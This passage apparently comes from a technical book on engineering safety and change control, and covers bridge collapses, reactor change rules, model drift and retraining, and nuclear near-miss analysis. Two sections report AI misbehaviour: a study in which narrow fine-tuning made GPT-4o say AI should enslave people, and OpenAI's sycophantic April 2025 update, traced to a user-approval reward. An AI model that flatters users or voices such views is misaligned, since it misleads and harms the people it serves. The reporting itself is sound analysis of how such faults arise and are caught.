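Engineers can sometimes use smaller partial factors without lowering the target at all. A designer has to allow for every strength that the concrete might turn out to have, but an engineer assessing a finished building can take samples. Feiri, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors*, examine a formula from the new European concrete code for adjusting the factor on resistance:

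γ_M = exp(0.8 × β × V) / μ.

V is the standard deviation of the resistance divided by its mean, and μ is the ratio of the mean resistance to the characteristic value. The code sets β at 3.8 for a 50-year period. If μ is 1 and measurements reduce V from 0.15 to 0.10, the factor falls from 1.58 to 1.36. This raises the calculated capacity by about 16% without any change to the structure. Measurements can also lower the calculated capacity if the samples are weaker or more variable than the designer assumed.

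### The Francis Scott Key Bridge

The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore opened in 1977. Early on 26 March 2024, the 300-metre container ship *Dali* lost power and steering and struck a pier beside the shipping channel. The main spans fell, and six road workers died. NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) reports that an inspection in May 2023 had rated the deck, superstructure and substructure satisfactory and found the pier protection in place and working.

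The inspectors may have been right. In 1980 another container ship, the *Blue Nagoya*, lost control and hit the same pier. It destroyed the pier's fender but caused only minor damage to the columns, and the owner rebuilt the fender to its original design. The *Dali* weighed about ten times as much as the *Blue Nagoya*, and it missed all four of the separate concrete structures meant to stop or deflect ships.

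The bridge's design standard had not mentioned ship collisions. After a ship brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida in 1980, US highway officials developed a method for calculating the risk and published it in 1991. For each pier and class of ship, the yearly frequency of collapse is

AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF,

where N is the number of ships a year, PA the chance that a ship goes off course, PG the chance that it then hits the pier, and PC the chance that the hit brings the bridge down. PF allows for anything that shields the pier. Adding the results gives the frequency for the whole bridge.

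Routine inspection reveals almost nothing about most of these quantities. If the number of ships doubles, so does the risk. If the ships also become heavy enough to raise PC from 10% to 50%, the risk is ten times what it was, even though the concrete looks the same to an inspector.

After the collapse, the NTSB did the calculation using recent traffic, which included 3,775 passages by ocean-going ships in 2023. It estimated an annual collapse probability of 0.0029, or about one collapse in 340 years. That is almost 30 times the guidelines' limit of 0.0001 for an important bridge. A single collapse can't confirm that estimate, but the owner could have made it beforehand. The 1991 guidelines recommended the calculation for older bridges, although neither their publisher nor the federal government could require it.

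NTSB's *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* (2025) traced the first blackout to a single loose wire on the ship. It also found that a lack of measures to protect the bridge from larger ships contributed to the collapse. Fixing wires reduces the probability that a ship goes off course (PA), and protecting piers reduces the damage when one goes off course for some other reason.

### Other bridges, same question

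The NTSB identified 68 other bridges that were probably designed before the guidelines took effect and had no recent assessment, and asked their 30 owners to calculate the risk. As of November 2025, according to the NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses to Safety Recommendations H-25-3 and H-25-4*, owners had found 14 bridges over the limit and 22 under it, and were still working on the calculations for the other 32. The NTSB did not check the owners' calculations.

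Maryland's Bay Bridge is one of the bridges over the limit. The Maryland Transportation Authority (2025) pointed out that inspectors had examined it every year for more than 30 years and found it in satisfactory condition, and that its pier protection complied with its federal permit. Both statements could be true while the bridge had a high risk of collapse from a ship collision. In the short term, the authority considered slowing ships, limiting them to one-way passage and controlling road traffic, with new pier protection to follow. ENR's *Pier Protection Upgrades Planned for Chesapeake Bay Bridge* puts the cost of the protection at $177 million.

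The Mackinac Bridge in Michigan is only 3% under the limit. Its owner's consultants calculated a collapse risk of 0.000097 a year and described this as "comfortably" acceptable, as quoted in WXYZ's *Mackinac Bridge falls below threshold of collapse risk from vessel collision*. If everything else stayed the same, 4% more ships would put the bridge over the limit, so the owner should record the traffic figures used and repeat the calculation when traffic changes.

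The problem extends beyond these bridges. In 2026 a Coast Guard inquiry found that bridge protection had not kept pace with ships' increasing size, and that a ship hitting a bridge was the most feared worst case at 8 of the 11 ports it evaluated, according to CBS News' *Coast Guard warns bigger ships pose risks to aging bridges*.

### Planning the response in advance

Port records showed that ships were growing, but no rule set the ship size at which the bridge's owner had to act. Civil engineers who build in soft ground address this problem with the observational method, which Ralph Peck, an American soil engineer, set out in a 1969 lecture.

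The engineer designs for the most probable ground conditions instead of the worst ones, but also works out how bad the conditions could be. Before construction starts, the engineer chooses what to measure, predicts the readings for both cases, and decides how to respond to any significant departure from the expected values. Workers then take the measurements and change the design as planned.

Suppose the retaining wall of a deep excavation is expected to move 20 mm and must not move more than 50 mm. Extra supports take five days to install. If the wall could move 2 mm a day, workers have to start installing them by the time it has moved 40 mm. If it could move 4 mm a day, they have to start by 30 mm. The movement that triggers a response therefore depends on the limit, how fast the wall could move, and how long the response takes.

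Peck insisted that the engineer have a solution even for very unlikely conditions. An engineer without one must design for the worst case from the start. Peck's method is also unsuitable if nobody can change the design during construction, and it gives little protection against sudden failures that give no measurable warning.

For the Key Bridge, such a plan could have specified a ship weight at which the owner would repeat the collision calculation, and a heavier one at which large ships would need tugs until new protection was ready. Because protection takes years to build, ships would have had to reach the first weight long before the largest ones arrived.

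### Do models age?

A learned system's weights do not wear out, but its performance can still fall over the years as its inputs change.

Davis and colleagues measured this in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They built seven models to predict kidney injury in patients at US veterans' hospitals and tested them on the following nine years of admissions. The models ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they overestimated the risk. This error grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the random forests and neural networks. The error was closely linked to changes in how often kidney injury occurred.

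A model can therefore rank patients correctly by risk even when its risk estimates are wrong. If it estimates a 10% risk for a group of patients and the true risk falls to 6%, the ranking may not change, but a hospital that treats everyone above 8% would now treat the whole group unnecessarily.

Sudden losses can be much larger. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor and colleagues trained models on older intensive-care records from a Boston hospital and tested them on later ones. After the hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008, the AUC of one model for predicting deaths fell by 0.29. Grouping the raw entries into clinical concepts such as heart rate reduced the drop to 0.06. Most of the loss therefore came from changes in how staff recorded measurements rather than changes in the patients.

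*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela and colleagues, 2022) tested four types of model on 32 datasets from health-care operations, transport, finance and weather. It found that performance declined with time since training in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly.

All three studies used old records, which makes the comparison clean but leaves out how people react to a model in use. They also predate today's large models, so their figures are a poor guide to how fast a system from 2026 will decline. But the same mechanism still applies to large models. A language model that learned a tax rate in training will keep giving it after the law changes, unless it can look up the new one.

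Updates are the other main source of change. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from extra formatting marks around the code, which a person could easily delete but which broke software that expected plain code. To a user who did not know about the update, the model would have seemed to deteriorate with age.

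"Ageing" is therefore a misleading word for most learned systems, because it suggests that time itself causes the decline. A model in a stable setting may need no replacement after five years, while another may fail a day after training if a supplier changes the format of its inputs. A system that keeps learning in use is a partial exception, because its weights do change. But new data causes that change, and the operator can restore an earlier copy exactly, whereas a bridge owner cannot return old steel to its original condition. The restored model would still have to work in today's conditions.

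### Scheduled and triggered retraining

An operator can retrain a model on a fixed schedule or when monitoring shows a problem. For slow decline, the best schedule follows from the same reasoning as the best interval between pump tests. Suppose retraining costs C, and each month since the last retraining adds an amount a to the monthly cost of errors. With an interval of T months, the average monthly cost is

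C / T + aT / 2,

which is lowest at T = √(2C / a). If retraining costs $18,000 and the monthly cost of errors grows by $1,000 each month, the best interval is six months.

Scheduled retraining responds slowly to abrupt change. If a new scanner arrives at a random time, the hospital will wait three months on average for the next retraining. The weekly sample of labelled images from the previous section could reveal the problem in about one month. But a trigger based on that sample needs a threshold high enough to avoid constant false alarms, so it can miss a decline that stays just below the threshold. Using a trigger for sudden changes and a schedule for slow ones covers both.

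Retraining may also be the wrong response. If a software fault inverts the colours of new images, the hospital should repair the software. If the new scanner is the cause, one month of data may include only a few hundred pneumonia images from it, perhaps too few to train on. Until there are more, the hospital can use the classifier only on images from the old scanners, much as a bridge owner posts a weight limit.

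Applying Peck's method would mean deciding this before the classifier goes into use. The plan would specify who investigates an alarm, how large a loss of accuracy leads to restricted use, and when the hospital switches the classifier off. Reviews could then be scheduled, with retraining only if a review finds a reason for it. Every retraining creates a new model that someone has to test and approve, so retraining without a reason adds risk.

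### Feedback loops

Both kinds of retraining assume that new data show how well the model works, which can be false if people act on its predictions. Saria and Subbaswamy warn that introducing a decision-support tool can change practice and so alter the data developers later train on.

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would deteriorate without early treatment. A model flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100, so half of its warnings are correct. Doctors treat all 160 early and prevent 40 of the 80 cases. In the records, only 40 of the 160 flagged patients deteriorated, so the model's warnings look half as accurate as they are.

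A trigger based on these records could start an unnecessary retraining and replace the model with a worse one. The new model would learn that patients with these warning signs have a 25% risk instead of 50%, because the old model's flags had led doctors to treat them early. If the new model stopped flagging these patients, doctors would stop treating them early and the deaths or emergencies would return.

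A feedback loop can also make a bad model look accurate. Saria and Subbaswamy give predictive policing as an example of a dangerous feedback loop. In a hypothetical case, two districts each have 100 offences a month. Police record 20% of offences in a district with extra patrols and 10% in one without, and they send the patrols wherever the records show more crime. If one district records slightly more crime by chance in the first month, it gets the patrols and records 20 offences the next month, while the other records 10. The prediction that it has more crime then appears correct every month, although both districts have the same amount.

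Bridge engineers face a milder version of this problem. If owners protect bridges with poor scour ratings, fewer of those bridges will fail, and the ratings will look less accurate than they were. This could account for some of the failures that Wirkijowski and Moon found in bridges with good ratings, though how many cannot be determined from their data.

The police could break the feedback loop by assigning some patrols at random, or by judging the model against surveys of victims, which depend less on where officers go. A hospital can't ethically withhold treatment at random from patients it believes are in danger, but it can record which patients received early treatment and why, and estimate what would have happened without it. Saria and Subbaswamy's causal graphs can represent such a change in treatment policy, but the estimate depends on recording everything that influenced the doctors'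 decisions. The hospital can also run the model for a few weeks before anyone sees its warnings, which gives it one set of results that the model did not affect.

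## Controlling changes to a system in use

Retraining a model, repairing a pump and resurfacing a bridge all change a system that was at least partly working, and each can introduce a new fault. Suppose a program fails on 1 demand in 10,000 because of a known fault, and fixing it has a 5% chance of adding a new fault that causes failure on 1 demand in 100. On average, the fix removes 1 failure per 10,000 demands and adds 5. If a review catches nine out of ten new faults, the fix adds only 0.5 and is worth making.

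Change control is the set of procedures for checking, approving and recording changes to a system in use. Its main drawback is delay, because the fault stays in place while people check the repair.

### The US rule on changes to reactors

Reactor owners make too many changes for the NRC to review each one in advance, so a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which ones need approval. Owners compare each change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the equipment, the procedures and the accidents the designers analysed.

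The rule, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR, covers anything that affects a design function, how the plant performs or controls that function, or the analysis showing that the plant will perform it. If the report assumes that operators open a valve within ten minutes, a new procedure that gives them twenty minutes is a change, even though the equipment stays the same.

The owner needs a licence amendment if the change alters the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. The owner also needs one if the change meets any of eight criteria, which cover changes that would:

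- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an analysed accident or the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of either
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the method of analysis described in the report

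Suppose an owner wants to replace the controllers on two emergency pumps with a more reliable digital model. Each pump becomes less likely to fail, so the change seems to pass the first criterion. But both new controllers run the same program, so one software fault could now stop both pumps. If the report covered only the pumps failing separately, this is a malfunction with a new result, and the owner needs approval.

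For changes made without approval, the owner must write an evaluation explaining why approval wasn't needed and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The owner must keep records of changes to the plant for as long as the licence lasts. It must also update the safety report periodically and, between updates, treat changes already made as part of the report. Each new change is therefore evaluated against the plant as it now is, but a long series of minimal increases could pass because each is compared only with the one before.

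The word "minimal" dates from a 1999 revision. Under the earlier rule, described in NRC (1999), a change needed approval if it involved an "unreviewed safety question". Read literally, that test covered any change that increased the probability of an accident, however slightly.

The San Onofre plant in California shows what can go wrong when an owner evaluates its own change. In 2010 and 2011 the owner replaced the steam generators, in which hot reactor water flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils water outside them. The new design had 377 more tubes in each generator and no central support column. The owner concluded under 50.59 that the design change did not need prior approval. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspectors found unusual wear in more than 3,000 tubes across the two reactors. Steam was making the tubes vibrate against each other, and the manufacturer's computer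 model had greatly underestimated the steam's speed. The owner closed the plant permanently in 2013.

The NRC's Inspector General later criticised the agency for missing opportunities to question the owner's evaluation. A full review might still have missed the fault if the reviewers had accepted the same computer model. Prior approval helps most when the reviewer checks the analysis using an independent method.

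### The revision proposed in 2026

The NRC announced a proposed major revision of the rule on 1 July 2026, as part of a package of more than 550 pages, but had not completed it by early October. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for comments. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

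NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would make two changes to 50.59. Owners could use PRA results to show that an increase in the likelihood of an accident or malfunction is minimal. They could also change some analysis methods without asking the NRC, provided they follow an approved programme for testing models and estimating their uncertainty.

*Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, gives the numerical limits. A change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year to the core damage frequency, and the plant's total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The limits for large early releases of radioactive material would be ten times lower. The owner would also have to maintain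 adequate defence in depth and safety margins.

In the power-cut example from the section on rare failures, staff restore power too late 10% of the time. If a new procedure raised this to 11%, it would add 0.33 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, below the limit of 0.5. An increase to 12% would add 0.66 and need NRC approval. But the example assumes a common-cause fraction of 5% for the generators. If the true fraction were 10%, the increase to 11% would add 0.56 and also exceed the limit. An owner whose PRA underestimates the risk could therefore make a change without the NRC approval it needs.

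The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted that PRA quality matters, but thought that decades of peer review had shown how to deal with it. It was more concerned that the draft guidance gives detailed risk limits but little on how to judge whether margins and defence in depth remain adequate. It recommended that the NRC concentrate on those judgements when it first audits changes that owners have approved for themselves.

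Such audits need experienced staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC has lost staff at an unusually high rate, and that one of its commissioners told Congress that its most experienced people were among those who left.

### The I-35W bridge

Bridge owners also have to update their calculations when the structure changes. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis opened in 1967 and collapsed into the Mississippi during the evening rush hour on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. The NTSB traced the collapse to the bridge's gusset plates, the flat pieces of steel that join the members of a truss. At one set of joints the plates were half an inch (13 mm) thick and should have been about twice that. The designers had made a mistake that neither their own checks nor the government's review caught.

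The bridge carried traffic with these plates for 40 years, but in that time its owner made it about 20% heavier. The owner added about 50 mm of concrete to the deck in 1977 and installed heavier barriers and railings in 1998. In 2007 a contractor had closed some lanes to resurface the road. On the day of the collapse, about 260 tonnes of sand, gravel, water, vehicles and equipment stood on the closed lanes near the weakest joints.

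Engineers should have been able to find the weakness by calculating a load rating, an estimate of the traffic a bridge can safely carry. But they usually rated the main members and left out the gusset plates, assuming that a joint is stronger than the members it connects. Suppose a truss member can carry a load of 300, its joint can carry 200, and the original load is 100 from the bridge's weight and 50 from traffic. A 20% increase in the bridge's weight raises the total to 170, and construction materials add another 35, bringing it to 205. A rating based on the member still shows a margin of almost 50%, although the joint is overloaded.

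Inspectors' photographs from 1999 and 2003 show that some of the plates had bowed. The NTSB criticised the general lack of attention to such distortion, so the collapse was partly a failure of inspection. Plates of the correct thickness would have carried the extra weight of the later modifications, so the modifications were not mistakes in themselves.

The NTSB recommended that owners of truss bridges without alternative load paths check every structural element, including gusset plates, before a modification that could significantly increase stresses. It also asked for guidance on materials stored on bridges during construction. The first recommendation resembles 50.59 because a planned change triggers a new calculation. But if the calculation is incomplete, repeating it for each change will still give an incomplete answer.

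### Regression and forgetting

Engineers could at least list the parts of the I-35W bridge that a heavier deck would affect, because loads follow known paths through the structure. They can often confine a change to one part, for example by replacing a pump with a similar one. The effects of retraining a neural network are much harder to confine, because many of its weights contribute to many different answers. An adjustment that corrects one answer may alter others that seem unrelated.

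A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. The term comes from software testing and is unrelated to regression in statistics. Forgetting is the loss of something a model learned earlier, caused by later training on other data. Saria and Subbaswamy warned of forgetting in 2019 and added that AI systems are harder to maintain because they have many interacting components.

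An average score doesn't show how many errors a new version corrects and how many it introduces. Suppose the old version is right on 850 of 1,000 test cases and the new one on 880. The new version might have corrected 30 errors and introduced none, or corrected 70 and introduced 40. It could even have corrected all 150 of the old errors and introduced 120. Testers have to compare the two versions case by case to find out.

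In the study described in the previous section, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on a set of visual puzzles. The score rose from about 25% to about 27%, but the June version failed some puzzles that the March version had solved. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues found similar regressions when they replaced one generation of the Llama language models with the next, even where the average improved. They trained a small additional component to help the new model keep the old one's correct answers, which reduced regressions by at most 40%.

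Training on a narrow task can also change behaviour far outside it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people, while the original model gave none. The training data were unusual and the questions were chosen because they revealed the effect, so the figure does not apply to ordinary updates. But a developer who had tested only the model's programming would have missed the change.

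Random variation makes regressions harder to count. If a language model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, two runs of the same version will show an apparent regression 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). Testers should first measure the rate of apparent regressions between two runs of the old version, then check whether the new version exceeds it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, shows how a model can pass its tests and still get worse in an important way. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and could encourage their doubts, anger or impulsive decisions.

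In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including newer data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During training, a model learns to produce answers that earn a high reward. OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the influence of the main one, which had kept sycophancy in check.

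Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.66. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68, so a moderate change in the weighting reverses the behaviour that training encourages.

Before the release, OpenAI ran safety evaluations and automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and programming. It also tried the new version with a small number of users. The automated results were good and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague warning. It released the update, and later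 called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a poor check on the testers' concern because it relied on users' approval. Users tend to like flattery, so their approval could rise as the fault got worse. The training reward had the same weakness, much as two identical pumps share a design fault.

By Sunday 27 April, complaints and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

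OpenAI then said that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality, could block a release even if the evidence was qualitative and the trial results were good. It planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some versions early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. These measures address the faulty release decision in April, but OpenAI wrote its account within days of the rollback, too early to report whether they worked.

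### Staged release and rollback

A developer can limit the damage from an undetected regression by releasing a new model in stages. The new model may first run in shadow mode, where it receives real requests but users see only the old model's answers. It then answers a small share of requests, and the developer increases that share if the results are acceptable.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and a new version makes a serious error on 1 in 1,000 of them. A full release would cause 1,000 errors on the first day, while a release to 1% of requests would cause about 10. The smaller release also gives staff fewer errors to notice, so the developer has to wait long enough for rare faults to appear.

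Running both versions on the same cases compares them more precisely than measuring each separately. In the earlier example, the new model corrected 70 errors and introduced 40. If the two versions were equally accurate, each of these 110 changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error. The difference of 30 is 2.9 times the standard deviation, √110, so the improvement is probably real. A hospital should still reject the update if the 40 new errors include most of the patients with a dangerous type of pneumonia.

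Rollback means restoring the old version when the new one turns out to be worse. The developer has to keep the old weights and the prompts, software and data formats used with them. Rollback brings back any faults the update had fixed, and it cannot undo harm already done.

### Predetermined change control plans

Medical devices raise a similar problem to reactors because a manufacturer may need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a device. If each retraining of a device's model required a new application, manufacturers might leave an ageing model in use. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

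FDA guidance, which it finalised for AI devices in December 2024, divides such a plan into three parts.

| Part | What the manufacturer provides | Example for an X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Retrain to read images from two new scanners |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change | Test on images kept out of training; release only if the new version misses no more cases than the old one on any scanner |
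| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the protocol controls them | More accurate on new scanners, but may forget the old ones |

The device must keep its intended use. A plan for the classifier could cover new scanners, but not a new use such as detecting tumours.

The quality of the protocol matters because the manufacturer applies it without further review. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the manufacturer tries 20 such versions on the test and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A good protocol therefore limits how often developers can reuse test images, or requires new ones.

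Manufacturers do use these plans. In February 2020, before the 2022 law, the FDA authorised software from Caption Health that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future modifications. An authorisation shows that the FDA accepted the plan, but it does not show whether later updates improved the device. Outsiders cannot easily check this because an update made under a plan does not require a new application, and the manufacturer keeps most of the records. The 50.59 rule at least requires reactor owners to send the NRC a regular summary of the changes they made on their own authority.

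The NRC has proposed a similar approach for analysis methods, in which it would approve an owner's process for checking models instead of each new model. In both cases the regulator has to judge whether a procedure will catch faults in a version that does not yet exist.

### A recall of driverless cars

In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The cars sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms extended, when children might be crossing. A US recall is a formal notice of a safety defect with a free remedy, which Waymo could provide by updating the software remotely. Waymo changed how the software responds to these buses and had updated the whole fleet by 17 November, before it filed the recall.

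Waymo cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, which records illegal passes with cameras on its buses, had counted 19 by Waymo cars since the school year began in August, including five in November, after the company had told the district about software changes. The district recorded more after the whole fleet had the new version, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

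The 19 passes average about 1.5 a week, so five in a few weeks does not show a decline, although some of the five came before the update had reached every car. These counts are too small to rule out a modest improvement, and they do not account for changes in the number of Waymo cars near school buses. If the old rate had continued, there would have been only a 5% chance of two school weeks without a pass. The bus cameras could therefore have provided good evidence of a complete repair within a month, but the further passes they recorded showed that the repair was incomplete.

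## Learning from accidents and near misses across an industry

Waymo could send a correction to its whole fleet because one company controls every car. Reactors belong to many owners, so a fault at one plant helps the others only if the plant's owner reports it, someone works out what it could have caused, and the other owners act. The US nuclear industry set up most of its arrangements for reporting, analyzing and acting on faults after an accident that closely resembled an earlier event at another plant.

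### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it, as designed. The valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light showed only the signal sent to the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the pressure, so they thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. More than two hours passed before they closed a backup valve, and about half of the core melted.

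Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a false signal closed a feedwater valve, and the relief valve opened nine times in quick succession before it stuck. The operators also cut back the emergency pumps. But the reactor was running at low power and they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the fuel was undamaged. The NRC later estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an event would lead to core damage.

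Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors, and some of its engineers recognised the danger. They proposed telling operators at all its plants when to leave the emergency pumps running. Colleagues in another department worried that this could overfill the cooling system. Nobody settled the question, and the new instructions did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident.

In 1978 the Lewis Committee, which reviewed the Reactor Safety Study, recommended using probabilistic risk assessment to analyse precursors, meaning events or degraded conditions that could have led to an accident had other things also failed. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, an NRC inquiry concluded that both the industry and the agency had to evaluate operating experience systematically. The NRC created an office to analyse operating data, with a precursor programme inside it. Also in 1979, US reactor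 owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects members' plants and circulates lessons among them. After Chernobyl, owners around the world founded a similar association, WANO.

Relief valves of this kind kept sticking, at Crystal River in Florida in 1980, Davis-Besse in 1985 and Turkey Point in Florida in 1986, but operators responded better. At Crystal River, about 70% of one group of instruments had failed, and the operator kept the emergency pumps running because there was too little reliable information to justify stopping them. This spilled about 160,000 litres of water into the containment but avoided the mistake made at Three Mile Island. At the other two plants, operators closed the backup valve. Three events are too few to prove that the lesson had spread, but they suggest that operators learned to respond to a stuck valve before engineers found one that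 would not stick.

### Scoring a near miss

Owners of US nuclear plants must report certain events to the NRC, such as an automatic shutdown with complications or the loss of a safety function. A national laboratory checks each report against a list of criteria and screens out about 85% of them. For the rest, an analyst can adjust a PRA model of that plant to match what happened and calculate how close the plant came to core damage.

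If the event is a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, the analyst sets its probability to 1, because it has happened, and calculates the chance of core damage from there. If equipment was out of order but nothing called on it, the score is the added risk over that time,

(F₁ − F₀) × t,

where F₁ is the core damage frequency with the equipment out of order, F₀ is the normal frequency and t is the time in years. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a web page on the method, gives the thresholds and the matching colours that the agency uses for inspection findings.

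| Chance of core damage | Precursor category | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Not a precursor | Green |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Precursor | White |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Precursor | Yellow |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Important precursor | Red |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Significant precursor | Red |

Take the plant with two emergency generators from the section on rare failures. Suppose one generator fails a test, and staff find that it could not have worked for the past 94 days. With only one generator left, the chance of having no emergency power after a loss of outside power rises from 6.9 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The core damage frequency rises by 68 per million reactor-years, and over 94 days that comes to

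68 × 94 / 365 = 18 in a million,

which is in the yellow band.

This assumes that the fault could not have affected the other generator. If the analyst cannot rule out a shared cause, the common-cause fraction of 5% gives the second generator about a 6% chance of failing too. The score is then about 110 in a million, which is red.

Overlapping faults matter even more. Suppose staff had taken the second generator out of service for five of the 94 days. The plant would have had no emergency power then, and those five days would add about 99 in a million, six times as much as the other 89 days combined. NRC analysts therefore search up to a year of other reports from the same plant for overlaps. They can miss some, because owners usually don't have to report the failure of a single train if the system has others.

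On 24 July 2024, Unit 1 of the South Texas plant lost outside power. The reactor shut down, and the emergency generators and feedwater pumps started. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) scores the event at 4 in a million, which is above the threshold for a precursor. The same loss of power at the two-generator plant in the example would score 120 in a million.

At the Waterford plant in Louisiana, a transformer failed and caught fire on 21 March. The reactor shut down, and half of the safety equipment had to run on its emergency generator. Too much water then flowed into the steam generators until operators intervened. The event scored 6 in a million, more than the one at South Texas, but the NRC did not count it. For disturbances, the agency raises the threshold to the score the plant would get for a permanent loss of its normal feedwater or condenser, which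 at Waterford is 18 in a million. The rule keeps routine shutdowns out of the statistics, but a worse event at a plant with a higher threshold can also go uncounted.

A system that recorded only mistakes would miss events that count even though nobody was at fault. In 2023 an emergency generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. The NRC found no deficiency in the owner's performance that had caused the failure, but still scored it at 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other.

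### The count of precursors

The NRC received 165 event reports for 2024 and analysed 24 of them as possible precursors, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (June 2026). Nine were precursors, and an inspection finding added a tenth. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74 precursors, the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began.

The yearly rate showed no significant trend over that decade. NRC staff see this as a sign that owners' risk management and the agency's oversight are working. But with an average of 7.4 precursors a year, the rate would have to roughly double or halve over ten years before the usual statistical test detected a trend. The only significant result was a fall at boiling-water reactors, but the staff ran nine such tests. If the tests were independent, there would be about a 37% chance of at least one false trend.

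Two events, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk from the 74 precursors, so the count is a poor measure of the overall danger. It also doesn't show the increase in precursors involving failed emergency generators. There were 16 of these in the last three years, equal to the previous record from 1990 to 1992.

The most serious near misses give better evidence of improvement. The NRC has identified more than 30 significant precursors from the 1970s, 12 from the 1980s, 3 from the 1990s and 1 since then, the hole in the lid at Davis-Besse in 2002. The United States had far more reactors in the 1990s than in the 1970s, so the rate per reactor fell even faster. Changes in the models may explain some of the fall. Seven of the 50 or so events happened at Davis-Besse, which suggests that a plant can have trouble learning even from its own experience.

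### Who gets to see the reports

An owner in another country can learn from a near miss only if someone shares the details. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that little of this information was public. The IAEA's database of about 4,000 events was open only to regulators and research institutions. WANO's database received several thousand reports a year and was open only to member companies that agreed to take part. Only the United States had published its precursor analyses.

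Owners may report more candidly if journalists and competitors cannot read the reports, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone acts on them. The shared reports cover only a small part of what happens. Owners also record thousands of minor events that they do not have to share with anyone, which the IAEA has called "currently lost learning opportunities".

The international severity scale for nuclear events, INES, gives too little weight to near misses. It runs from 0 to 7, and each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity, so Wheatley and colleagues point out that an event with a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 accident should score about 6. But INES gives at most a 3 to events that do no actual harm, while a single death with no damage to the fuel scores 4.

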